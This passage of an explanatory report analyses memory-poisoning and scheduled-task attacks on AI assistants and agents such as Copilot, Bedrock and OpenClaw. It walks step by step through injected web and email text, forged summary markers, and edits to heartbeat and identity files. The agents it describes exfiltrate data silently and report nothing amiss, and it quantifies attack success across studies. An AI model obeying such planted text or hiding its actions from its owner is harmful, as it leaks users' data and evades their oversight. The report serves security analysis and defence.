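The consumer version of Copilot is a separate product with its own memory tools. Rehberger planted memories there too, and Microsoft reported a fix that same December. He also used an uploaded file to make the Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could open web addresses, read out its memories of the user and open an address containing them. Attackers may therefore target an agent's memory to steal what it contains, as well as to plant information that persists.

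In December 2025, researchers at the security company Varonis reported another way to write to the consumer Copilot's memory. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a web page whose hidden text Copilot saved as a memory while giving the user an ordinary summary. The company found no sign that anyone had used the attack outside its tests. It also notes that the memory survives a password change and the removal of every logged-in device, the usual first steps after a break-in.

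On 18 August 2026, Microsoft released patches for a chain of flaws in Copilot. A web page could change what Copilot remembered, and a link could make it run an attacker's request and send private data out. The advisory's title, "Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" (Microsoft, 2026), describes the data theft but not the change to Copilot's memory.

### Amazon Bedrock: an attack on the summary

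The ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot attacks all made the model call a memory tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an automatic summary instead in 2025. The team built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read web pages. They used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents.

When a Bedrock session ends, the service gives the whole conversation, including the text of any web page the agent has read, to a language model and asks it to summarize the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The default prompt includes an instruction never to forget any detail, which is a risk when a detail comes from an attacker. Bedrock can keep the summary for up to a year, and it adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

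The attack went as follows.

1. The user gave the assistant a link from the attacker. The page looked normal, and its hidden text was aimed only at the model that would write the summary.
2. The assistant answered the user's question about the page. The hidden text had no bearing on that question, so nothing odd appeared in the reply.
3. The session ended. Bedrock uses markers to separate the conversation from the instructions for summarising it, and the page contained forged copies of them. The model took the attacker's text for part of its instructions and copied it into the summary as a "validation goal".
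4. Several days later the user came back to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool with which it read web pages.

Blocking the memory tool after the assistant read untrusted content would not have stopped this attack, because the assistant never called a memory tool. Anyone who watched only the assistant's replies and actions in the first session would have seen nothing suspicious. The forged markers exploited the kind of role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

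Unit 42 ran the test without Bedrock's optional guardrails, which look for prompt attacks. Amazon replied that turning them on gives effective protection, and Unit 42 accepts that they can stop this attack. Unit 42 does not consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. The published test covers only one model, Amazon's Nova Premier, with the guardrails off, so it shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence about a well-configured service.

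### Companies that plant recommendations

Outside research, the people known to have tried this on a large scale were marketers. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported on the practice, which it called AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and law.

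The instruction usually came from a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant and filled the message box with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to memorise. Website owners could generate the buttons with free tools, whose makers advertised them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

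Strictly speaking, this is memory poisoning without indirect prompt injection. The planted text arrives as the user's own message, so a defense that looks for instructions in documents and web pages would not find it. The text also asks the assistant to "remember" something, a cue that memory tools respond to. OpenAI gives such a request as an example of what led the original ChatGPT memory to save a note. Users may have a moment to notice the text. According to Varonis, such a link in the consumer Copilot normally only filled in the message box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis's own attack included an undocumented addition to the link that removed this step.

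Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants saved the text or how many users received a slanted recommendation. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours that people had reported in Copilot no longer worked when Microsoft checked. The count also leaves out any button that never appeared in an email. The count is good evidence that ordinary companies were willing to do this, but we can infer little from it about how well it worked.

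### Facts, preferences and standing instructions

What a planted memory can do depends partly on whether it states a fact, favours something or gives an order.

A false fact matters when the assistant uses it to answer a question. A false age of 102 is mostly a nuisance. But Varonis planted a memory that a known software vulnerability posed no risk, and an administrator who relied on Copilot's answer might leave a machine unpatched. If the assistant can act, a false fact can also spoil a task the user requested, as in Nadia's grocery order. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues left a value out of their later tasks so that the agent had to take it from memory.

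A planted preference influences choices between reasonable options, so no single answer has to be wrong. Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance director who clicks a summary button on a blog, then weeks later asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers and signs a contract worth millions. It also suggests that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might give extra weight to an injection in a visitor's comment there, since many trustworthy sites allow comments. Microsoft reports no test of either scenario.

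A standing instruction can take effect in conversations unrelated to the page it came from. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a planted memory made ChatGPT answer every question with a maintenance notice until the user found and deleted the memory. An instruction can do little worse than that if the assistant can only write text to its user. SpAIware and the Bedrock attack were more serious because those assistants could also contact an outside server. Since the instruction stays in memory while the product changes, it may later run in an assistant with more tools than the one that saved it.

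The wording of a memory doesn't reliably show whether it is an instruction or a preference. Rehberger phrased the maintenance memory as something the user really likes, and Copilot saved the password leak as something the user wants. Someone checking the list for instructions could have mistaken both for the user's preferences.

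## How often are planted memories stored, recalled and acted on?

The demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot showed that a stranger's page can plant a memory, but they give little idea of how often this works. Six studies from 2026 ran such attacks hundreds or thousands of times. Their headline figures range from about 50 percent to 99.8 percent, largely because the researchers counted different things.

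### Three steps, multiplied

A planted memory has to get through three steps before it does any harm. The agent must save the attacker's text (writing), the software must put it back into the model's context in a later session (retrieval), and the model must then behave as the attacker wanted (use). Write *W*, *R* and *U* for success at these steps. The chance of harm in one later session is

P(*W*) × P(*R* given *W*) × P(*U* given *W* and *R*).

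Each factor covers only the cases that passed the previous step, so a study can report a high rate of use even if hardly any attacks get that far.

Take some invented numbers. An agent saves the attacker's text 95 percent of the time. In each later session on a related subject, there is a 35 percent chance that the note both comes back and changes what the agent does. For a single session, the attack succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.35, or about 33 percent. Over five such sessions, a stored note has a 0.65⁵ chance of never taking effect, which is about 12 percent. The chance of at least one deferred action is then

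0.95 × (1 − 0.65⁵) ≈ 0.84.

So an attack that fails in most sessions can still be likely to work by the end of the week.

This calculation assumes that sessions are independent, so that once the note is in memory, whether it takes effect in one session doesn't change the chance that it will in the next. That assumption could be badly wrong. Suppose instead that 35 percent of stored notes take effect in every session and the rest never do. The rate per session is the same, but four more sessions don't raise the chance of at least one deferred action, which stays at 33 percent. The average number of deferred actions per victim is about 1.7 in both cases, but under independence most victims suffer at least one, while in the other case a third suffer all five and the rest suffer none.

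### Writing

*Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026, reports the highest rates of planted memories being stored. It uses 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing, patent or piece of code, with a false memory about the user. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200 how it uses its tools. The attacker controls only the document.

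The researchers searched for one reusable template instead of writing a new attack for each pair. One language model proposed wordings, and another explained why unsuccessful ones had failed. A third judged the results and counted an attempt as a success only if the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

| Model | Saved, memory aimed at what it says | Saved, memory aimed at what it does | Acted on, once retrieved for a related task |
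|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The writing rates in the table are for assistants that save memories with a tool call. When a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save, the rates for the 500 conversational memories dropped to between 14 and 86 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the ranking may no longer hold.

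Much of the attack's success comes from its template. An older attack, which hides the same false memory in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save it only 4 percent of the time. A developer who tested only that attack could easily conclude that the product was safe. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when tested with the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

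The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This is good evidence that the laboratory results carry over to real products. But the researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the test doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed on the public websites.

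Some agents save nearly everything they receive, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade them to store anything. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested personal assistants that process incoming email and calendar invitations on their own. In one example of their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. They ran 16 such scenarios five times each on five memory designs and four models, most of them small, starting from the memories of an invented working week. The assistants stored the attacker's text about 98 percent of the time. The only two designs that ever lost it, Mem0 and ExpeL, transform what they receive before saving it.

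That kind of rewriting is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants a memory to take effect only when a later request contains particular words. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) compared two earlier attacks on a store that keeps text verbatim and on Mem0. AgentPoison (2024), which assumed an attacker could write directly into the agent's database, succeeded 72 percent of the time on the verbatim store and 2 percent on Mem0. MINJA (2025), which needed only an ordinary conversation with the agent, fell from 45 to 3 percent.

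Memory software like Mem0 keeps what look like useful facts and drops the rest, so it may discard a meaningless trigger, reword it or store it in a separate note from the instruction. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues chose a trigger that resembles a name, since language models tend to copy names unchanged, and put it in one coherent sentence with the false information. Mem0 then stored both parts together in 94 to 98 percent of attempts. With the same trigger but no linking sentence, it kept both parts only about half the time, and the attack never succeeded.

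Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, instead tested which kinds of injected text agents save to memory. They ran their test suite of 3,240 cases, MPBench, on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another open-source agent with long-term memory, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both. OpenClaw saved the attacker's text in 18 percent of cases when the text simply ordered it to remember something, and in 68 percent when the text told it to wait until the user agreed to something, as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.

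When false statements contained no instructions, OpenClaw saved them to memory 8 percent of the time and Hermes 65 percent of the time. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's looser rules about what to keep.

### Retrieval

Planted memories are recalled far more often when the user's later request is on a related subject. In *Hidden in Memory*, a separate model picked the memories relevant to each new request. It picked the planted one in 90 to 98 percent of sessions on a related subject, and in 3 to 18 percent of sessions on an unrelated one. Torres and colleagues also tested a standard prompt injection that was not adapted to the later request. The assistants stored it about as often as they stored GhostWriter, but it affected a later request in at most 17 percent of cases.

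After a planted memory was saved, Hermes went on to behave as the attacker wanted in 65 percent of cases, and OpenClaw in 17 percent. Dash and colleagues think much of this difference comes from how the agents load memory. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in its memory only if the model calls a search tool.

In a search-based memory, the planted note also competes with everything else in the store. Zang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, gave each agent 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answers to the questions they planned to ask. When the search returned only its best match, their attack succeeded from start to finish 34 to 39 percent of the time. With five matches, it succeeded 67 to 73 percent of the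 time. With 3,000 harmless memories in the store, the attack still succeeded 59 to 69 percent of the time.

Software can also store a text accurately and then fail to return it. *MemoryDojo*, from November 2026, compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna. One, Graphiti, keeps a record of each session but answers searches with short facts about how people and things are related. It stored the attacker's text in 98 percent of runs but returned it in only 33 percent of later tasks, so its search limited the attack even though it wasn't designed as a security measure. A-MEM, which searches notes of whole sessions, returned the text in 90 percent of later tasks.

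### Use

*Hidden in Memory* is best known for finding that planted memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations. This range, from the last column of the table above, covers only sessions in which the planted memory was already in the model's context and the task was related to it. For unrelated tasks, the corresponding range was 6 to 17 percent. The paper's introduction calls 60 to 89 percent a retrieval rate, but this must be a mistake, because the results table gives retrieval rates of 94 to 98 percent for the same tasks.

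Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out in the table because it rarely saved a memory aimed at its actions (6.5 percent) but acted on one in 60 percent of related tasks if the memory was already there. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. The attack succeeded 88 percent of the time when other software wrote the memories and Claude only answered questions, but 12 percent of the time when Claude ran the Hermes agent and also decided what to save. With GPT-5.4, the success rate fell only from 85 to 71 percent.

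Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps more when a model selects what to store than when it answers from stored text. This is plausible because text retrieved from memory no longer looks like it came from an outside source. If they are right, a product that uses a cheap model to write memories and a model with stronger safety training to answer questions loses most of the benefit of that training.

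Planted memories changed the behavior of the assistants that Torres and colleagues tested in about 60 percent of cases on average. They describe this as the rate after the memory was retrieved, so the rate across all attempts may be a little lower. ExpeL was the hardest to influence, at 28 to 63 percent depending on the model, probably because it uses memories as examples of how past tasks went rather than as facts.

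The figures in *MemoryDojo* are much lower. With an untuned attack, retrieving the planted memory led the agent to carry out the attacker's goal only about a quarter of the time in four of the systems, and 14 percent of the time in Mem0. This is partly because *MemoryDojo*'s attacker wants the agent to do something the user never mentioned, such as transferring ten dollars to a fixed account. In the related tasks of *Hidden in Memory*, the false memory resembles a preference or a requirement of the job, so one action can fulfil both the user's request and the attacker's goal.

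### The whole chain

MPBench reports an average attack success rate of 50.46 percent, counting an attack as successful once the malicious text is in memory. After an average of 41.05 percent of those successful writes, the agent's behavior on a related request in a later session reflected the planted text. MPBench calls this second measure the "retrieval success rate", but it covers both retrieval and use.

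Multiplying the two measures for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. The published averages combine both agents and describe neither well. Waiting for the user's agreement got text into OpenClaw's memory almost four times as often as a direct order did, but OpenClaw then acted on that text much less often. The calculated end-to-end rates are therefore similar, at about 9 percent for waiting and 8 percent for a direct order.

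*Hidden in Memory* also reports rates for the complete chain. On related requests, the attack changed what the assistant said in 41 to 74 percent of cases and what it did in 3 to 66 percent, depending on the model. The 3 percent must be Claude's, since no other model saved so few of these memories. On unrelated requests, no rate was above 5 percent. Measuring each step separately can evidently overstate the rate for the complete chain, since GPT-5.4's separate rates for actions (97, 98 and 83 percent) multiply to 79 percent, well above the 66 percent maximum for actions in the complete chain.

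Zang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the steps interfere with one another. They tested four existing attacks with the attacker's text reworded to resemble the user's likely requests. The rewording was meant to help retrieval, but it reduced the rate at which the text was written to memory from 59 to 47 percent. The memory software then rewrote the text again, which removed some of the added cues and cut retrieval from 93 to 78 percent.

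Their own attack, PipePoison, works on the chain as a whole. The attacker builds copies of likely victims' systems, tries a text on them and scores each step from 0 to 1. With scores *w*, *r* and *u* for writing, retrieval and use, the losses are

1 − *w*, *w*(1 − *r*) and *wr*(1 − *u*).

The attacker revises only the part of the text responsible for the largest loss, then tries again. If the scores for storage, retrieval and use are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the losses are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.36. The attacker therefore works on retrieval first, even though use has the lowest score. Making a memory more persuasive helps little while half of the stored copies are never retrieved.

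When the copies matched the victim's system, PipePoison succeeded from start to finish in 73.4 percent of cases. Without an attack, the agents did what the attacker wanted only 0.35 percent of the time. When both the victim's software and its model were new to the attacker, the success rate was still 58 to 64 percent. With longer tuning, the attack succeeded 91 percent of the time on a matching system but only 46 to 58 percent elsewhere, so an attacker who doesn't know which assistant the victim uses is better off stopping early.

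### Over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* can test the independence assumption because it follows each agent through a run of 3 to 60 tasks, each in a new session. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, usually in the first task. *MemoryDojo* measures the share of later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and the share of runs in which this happens at least once.

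With Letta and an untuned attack, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 15.3 percent of later tasks. If successes were independent across tasks, about 65 percent of runs would have included at least one, given their lengths, but only 16.7 percent did. If those runs were of average length, the agent must have carried out the goal in more than nine tenths of their later tasks. Successes were less concentrated with A-MEM, where the agent carried out the goal in 21 percent of later tasks. Independence would predict at least one success in about 75 percent of A-MEM runs, and the actual share was 46 percent.

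The successes therefore cluster, and the 84 percent in the invented example is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Part of the clustering comes from combining four kinds of work whose attack goals differ in difficulty. Letta's design probably accounts for more of it, because a note stored in its always-visible block appears in every session, while any other note appears only when a search retrieves it.

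Agents can also strengthen a planted memory by obeying it. After carrying out the attacker's goal, an agent may save a record of what it did, and the next search can return both the planted text and that record, which looks like a precedent. When the researchers tuned the attack for Letta, the share of retrievals that contained both rose from 21 to 53 percent, and the share of later tasks affected rose from 15 to 46 percent. The tuning also changed the wording, so the saved records may not be why more tasks were affected.

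Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In another set, the researchers first loaded an average of 48 ordinary conversations, and at most 5.3 percent of later tasks were affected in any system. In Letta the share was zero, compared with a steady 15 percent or so in comparable runs without the conversations. With Memora, however, 45 percent of runs included at least one affected task. The simple formula, which assumes that tasks are affected independently, gives about 59 percent, so it is roughly right here. For someone who has used an assistant for months, a planted memory is unlikely to affect any particular task, but it may well affect at least one of the next twenty.

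### Why the figures differ

| Study | Who the attacker is | What they control | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory* | The author of a document | The document | The assistant saves the false memory; separately, it acts on a retrieved one | 6.5–99.8% saved with a memory tool; 60–89% acted on in related tasks |
| Dash and colleagues | The author of outside content | A page, email, file or tool result | The text is in memory; separately, a stored text changes later behavior | 50.46%; 41.05% |
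| Torres and colleagues | An outsider or a business contact | An email or calendar invitation | The assistant stores the text; separately, it acts on it | About 98%; about 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | Someone who can talk to the agent, such as a colleague who shares it | A message, and trigger words in the later request | The answer follows the planted text | Up to 95% |
| Zang and colleagues | Someone who publishes online and has test copies of agents | One item in a tool's output | The agent meets the attacker's goal after all three steps | 73.4% on matching systems; 58–64% on entirely new ones |
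| *MemoryDojo* | Whoever controls one tool result | Text at the end of that result | The agent carries out the goal in at least one later task of a run | 15–46% of runs untuned; 30–71% tuned |

Definitions don't fully explain the differences in reported rates, because results for the same attack can vary widely between laboratories. When Zang and colleagues reran GhostWriter, agents stored it 42 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent in the original study. The attack succeeded from start to finish in 32 percent of cases. An attack they call Sleeper, apparently the one from *Hidden in Memory*, got into memory 41 percent of the time.

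Their test was harder in several ways. The attacker's text was one of three items in a tool's output, and the memory systems were different. The number of items has a large effect. PipePoison succeeded in 71 to 76 percent of cases when its text arrived alone, and in 47 to 52 percent when it was one of ten items. Zang and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own attack carefully than to tune its rivals, so the comparison may favor PipePoison.

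The 95 percent rate for MemPoison applies only when the later request contains the trigger, a condition the other attacks avoid. Wang and colleagues themselves added the trigger. A real user would have no reason to type an invented name, so an attacker would need to get it into the conversation another way, such as by hiding it in a second document that the user asks the agent to read. The published rate does not account for the chance that this fails.

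Every study also starts with the agent reading the malicious text, and most then supply a later request that suits the attack. To estimate the risk to an actual user, one would have to multiply any of these percentages by the chance that the user's assistant reads such a text at all, which none of the six studies measured.

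## How does an injection get into an agent's schedule?

A planted memory has no effect until the user asks for something that brings it back into the context. If the agent also starts itself on a timer, the attacker doesn't have to wait for that request. When an instruction is planted in the text the agent reads at every start, the agent can carry it out within the hour and repeat it all day, even when the user is away.

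Researchers have demonstrated this on OpenClaw and similar agents. OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in late 2025, and it soon had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (McCauley, Schulz et al., *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, 2026). The owner talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands on the owner's computer.

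### What OpenClaw does while its owner is away

OpenClaw keeps its lasting instructions in plain text files in a folder called the workspace. SOUL.md describes the agent's identity, tone and limits, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. In the design that the attacks below exploited, a third file, HEARTBEAT.md, listed standing tasks such as checking for urgent email. The software copied these files into the system prompt, and the agent could edit them with its normal file tools.

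The heartbeat was the timer that put the task list to use. OpenClaw's documentation from mid-2026 describes how it worked.

1. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, the software sent the model a fixed message. It told the model to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply with a set code if nothing needed attention.
2. The model did the tasks on the list, using the same tools as in any other turn.
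3. If the reply began or ended with the code and had no more than 300 other characters, the software discarded it, and the owner saw nothing.

The third step keeps the agent from sending its owner 48 messages a day to report that all is well. But it also means the agent can do something harmful during a heartbeat and then report that nothing needed attention. The chat window hides the timer's message too, although a full transcript may remain on disk.

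By default, the heartbeat ran in the agent's main session, the same conversation the owner used to chat with it. This let the agent connect a new email with something the owner had mentioned an hour earlier. It also meant that whatever the agent read during a heartbeat was still in its context when the owner next typed a message.

OpenClaw also has a scheduler for jobs such as summarizing overnight news at seven every morning. Each job has its own timetable and prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the scheduler runs outside the model and stores its jobs on disk, so they survive a restart. A job can deliver its results to a chat or a web address.

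### Why the copy carries more weight than the email

Suppose an email tells the agent to check a certain web page every half hour. When OpenClaw fetches the email, it puts markers around the text and warns the model not to trust it. If the agent copies the instruction into HEARTBEAT.md anyway, it leaves out the markers. At the next heartbeat, the model receives the instruction in its system prompt, along with a message telling it to follow the file strictly, so the instruction appears to come from the agent's owner.

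Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* describes an attack built on this difference. The researchers wrote a harmless skill, an add-on that gives the agent a new procedure. During installation, the skill prompted the owner to add one line to HEARTBEAT.md so that the agent would run the skill's maintenance routine at each heartbeat. The routine checked for updates and applied any changes listed in the skill's change log. The researchers later updated the change log with an instruction to send out the agent's configuration file. The new text came from the internet, but the agent read it from its own workspace, where the software adds no markers.

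OpenClaw did not accept this as a vulnerability. It replied that it trusts the workspace by design, and that an owner who points the heartbeat at someone else's routine has chosen to trust that person. This is a fair answer when the owner wrote the line in HEARTBEAT.md. But the agent can also write to that file, so a line there doesn't prove that the owner wanted it.

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer compare the problem to breaking a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should not be able to modify the instructions it is executing. OpenClaw broke that rule by building its system prompt from files that the model could rewrite. The researchers also found that the markers on outside text were easy to get around in early 2026. OpenClaw applied them only to certain sources, such as Gmail and fetched web pages, and it removed exact copies of the markers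 from outside text but not near copies.

### Editing the standing task list

McCauley and colleagues published their own attack on 3 February 2026. A user asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page imitates the model's private reasoning, the kind of forgery that Ye and colleagues studied. The text leads the model to download and run a script, which adds a few lines to HEARTBEAT.md. The agent then checks the attacker's website for new tasks at every heartbeat and carries them out. To avoid waiting half an hour during the demonstration, the researchers added a second trigger, a greeting from the user. OpenClaw never asked for the owner's approval.

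McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that they could have done whatever they liked as soon as the script ran. An attacker who can run any command on a computer hardly needs a heartbeat, but HEARTBEAT.md gave them persistence. A few lines of text in that file, which the owner expects the agent to use, kept the agent returning to them through its own routine.

Rehberger took a similar route in March 2026 in Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*. He emailed an OpenClaw agent that processed new mail automatically, so nobody had to ask for a summary. The injected text made the agent add an instruction to the heartbeat file, and the agent began checking his server for tasks written in plain English. In one test, he had the agent open the owner's inbox and send him a screenshot.

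Rehberger chose the heartbeat over the agent's other files because it ran often, it ran in the main session, and the owner would not see the replies. He also expected it to use a weaker model. OpenClaw suggested a cheaper model for heartbeats to save money, and its example was a very small one that runs on the owner's own machine. Small models are generally easier to fool, so he recommends saving money by running the heartbeat less often instead.

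Rehberger also suspects that an agent treats a malicious step as more normal each time it carries it out. This is plausible in a shared session, because the record of earlier compliance stays in the context. *MemoryDojo* similarly found that agents retrieved records of their own past compliance. Rehberger did not test his idea, and one of his own agents behaved the opposite way.

### What went wrong for the attacker

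That agent followed the planted instructions for a while and then ignored them. Others carried out only some of the instructions in the heartbeat file. One OpenClaw agent noticed the planted text only later, while condensing its daily notes into a memory file. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the attacks than other models, but after some testing Rehberger found wordings that reliably got past it.

These are anecdotes from one researcher's machines, and he gives no success rates. But they suggest that hijacking an agent is less reliable than installing ordinary malware, which does the same thing every time it runs. Rehberger expects attackers to lose some control over what their attacks do.

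A timer makes up for much of this unreliability. Take an invented agent that obeys the planted line in only one heartbeat out of ten. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes there are 48 a day, so if each run is independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in a day is

1 − 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.994.

As with planted memories, it is doubtful that repeated attempts are independent, since an agent that has stopped following the injected instructions may never follow them again. Repetition also helps the attacker less when a task has many steps, since an agent that skips a different step each time may never finish it. A careless agent is therefore less of a problem for an attacker who wants one email forwarded than for one who wants a company's network searched.

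### Creating a timed job

NanoClaw, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw, has no heartbeat, so Rehberger's injected text made the agent create a recurring task in its scheduler instead. The agent set up the task without flagging the text as suspicious and began to check in with his server. His post gives the source of the text as a website in one place and an uploaded file in another.

For an attacker, a scheduled job has some advantages over a line in a task list. It has its own timetable, and its prompt contains only the attacker's instructions, without other tasks that could distract the model. The scheduler keeps starting the job until someone removes it.

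The NanoClaw result is weak evidence of how well current models resist injection. Rehberger found that the default installation did not specify a model, so the software fell back on a very old one, which he thinks was Claude Sonnet 3.5. He says this made the attack very easy.

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* (February 2026) is often the more alarming example because it describes a three-step attack that uses a scheduled job to protect a change to the agent's identity.

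1. An employee's OpenClaw agent reads a document that looks like ordinary business text. An injection further down makes it connect itself to a new chat account, which the attacker controls.
2. The attacker uses that chat to tell the agent to create a scheduled task on the employee's Windows computer.
3. Every two minutes the task rewrites SOUL.md, adding an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's website.

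OpenClaw includes SOUL.md in the agent's context in every interaction, so the planted instruction applies to everything the agent does. If the employee repaired the file, the task would undo the repair within two minutes. Closing the attacker's chat account would not help either, because the agent would keep fetching instructions from the website. And because Windows runs the task, restricting OpenClaw's own scheduler would not affect it.

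However, the document only opened a channel to the attacker, who then gave the order to create the job. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of how much damage a job can do once an attacker is in control, but weaker evidence that an injection can plant such a job without an attacker's further instructions. Rehberger's attack on NanoClaw is better evidence for that.

Some agents limit how a job can change the schedule. Hermes, made by Nous Research, disables its scheduling tools while a timed job is running so that jobs cannot multiply out of control. This should also keep a planted job from using those tools to create others, but it does not stop the first one.

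### The health check that the owner requests

In the April 2026 version of OpenClaw that Maloyan and Namiot examined, only the owner could use the scheduling tool, so a stranger in a group chat could not schedule a recurring job by asking the agent. Their scenario gets around this restriction by having the owner make the request.

1. An attacker sends an email with a helpful tip about running a daily health check. The text includes a web address where the results should go, and the address belongs to the attacker.
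2. The agent summarises the email and stores the summary as a memory note. The note keeps the address.
3. For several days nothing happens. The agent has saved a note about a tip in an email, which is what owners want it to do.
4. The owner remembers the tip and asks the agent to set up the daily health check from that email.
5. The agent finds the note and creates a job, with the attacker's address as the place to send the results.
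6. The software checks who is asking. It is the owner, so the software accepts the job.
7. The scheduler runs the job every day and sends the report to the attacker.

The attacker sent the agent a single message that contained no order. The owner approved a health check but not the address its report would go to, and the software had no way to treat the two differently. The agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that the attacker supplies the address, which corresponds to the file name, and the owner gives the command. Even an owner who watched the agent work would see only that it was using the scheduling tool, as they had asked. The attacker's gain depends on the report, which could be trivial or include details useful for a break-in.

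Maloyan and Namiot confirmed in OpenClaw's source code that the scheduler accepted any web address as a destination, and that it checked who was making a request but not where the data in the request came from. They did not run the whole attack on a working agent. The attack works only if the owner has enabled the scheduler and outgoing connections.

The researchers did test the fifth step, in 20 trials with an unnamed frontier model. They gave it the note, marked as outside content, together with OpenClaw's security warning and the owner's request. The model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 trials and an empty job in the other. In a two-stage variant, 7 of 10 trials ended the way the attacker wanted. With only ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 35 to 93 percent.

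The owner had asked for the health check described in the email, and the email named an address. A model that left the address out would have done less than its owner asked, so it would be a little unfair to say that the model was fooled. The trials show that a written warning in the context is not enough to stop the job. They do not show how often an owner would act on such a tip, and the attack depends on that more than on anything the model does. Maloyan and Namiot also designed a gate, covered in a later section, that would check where the address came from before the scheduler accepts the job.

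Researchers tested the first two routes by attacking agents they had set up for the purpose. Maloyan and Namiot tested only part of the third, on a model alone. None of them tested the scheduled tasks in ChatGPT. OpenAI runs that scheduler itself and can restrict it in ways that the owner of an OpenClaw agent may not think of. Criminals have attacked OpenClaw's users with a simpler method that doesn't need the schedule. McCauley and colleagues report that several skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library of add-ons, contained instructions for the agent to install Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords from Macs.

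### When the heartbeat does the reading

Besides triggering planted actions, the timer can expose the agent to new injections, because many owners use the heartbeat to monitor email, news or group chats. The agent then reads strangers' text when nobody has asked it to and nobody is watching.

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text needs to contain an instruction. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, and filled it with ordinary-looking misinformation. Some posts recommended a version of a software package with a known security flaw. Others promoted the riskier of two invented financial services or cited research papers that do not exist. They tested five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all using Claude Haiku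 4.5.

In the first experiment, an agent read a false post during a heartbeat, and its owner then asked a related question in the same session. The researchers counted an agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or used the fake paper. When a moderator wrote the post and every comment agreed with it, agents with a bold personality were misled 61 percent of the time and sceptical ones 17 percent. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's rank. That helps an attacker, who may never become a moderator but can easily open several accounts and post agreeing comments.

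Access to web search did not reliably protect the agents. Some did not use it, and others searched but believed the post anyway. With search available, the bold agents were misled on the financial questions 92 percent of the time, up from 67 percent without it, although each figure seems to come from only 12 runs.

The second experiment tested whether the misinformation reached long-term memory. After the heartbeat, the agent did unrelated work, and the owner ended the session with one of five messages, ranging from no request to save anything to an explicit order to review the session and save useful findings. The researchers then opened a new session and asked a question about the post's subject. In a third experiment, the false post was one of 20 that the agent browsed.

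| What the owner asked the agent to save | One post: saved | One post: later answer misled | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: later answer misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting (a casual hint) | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
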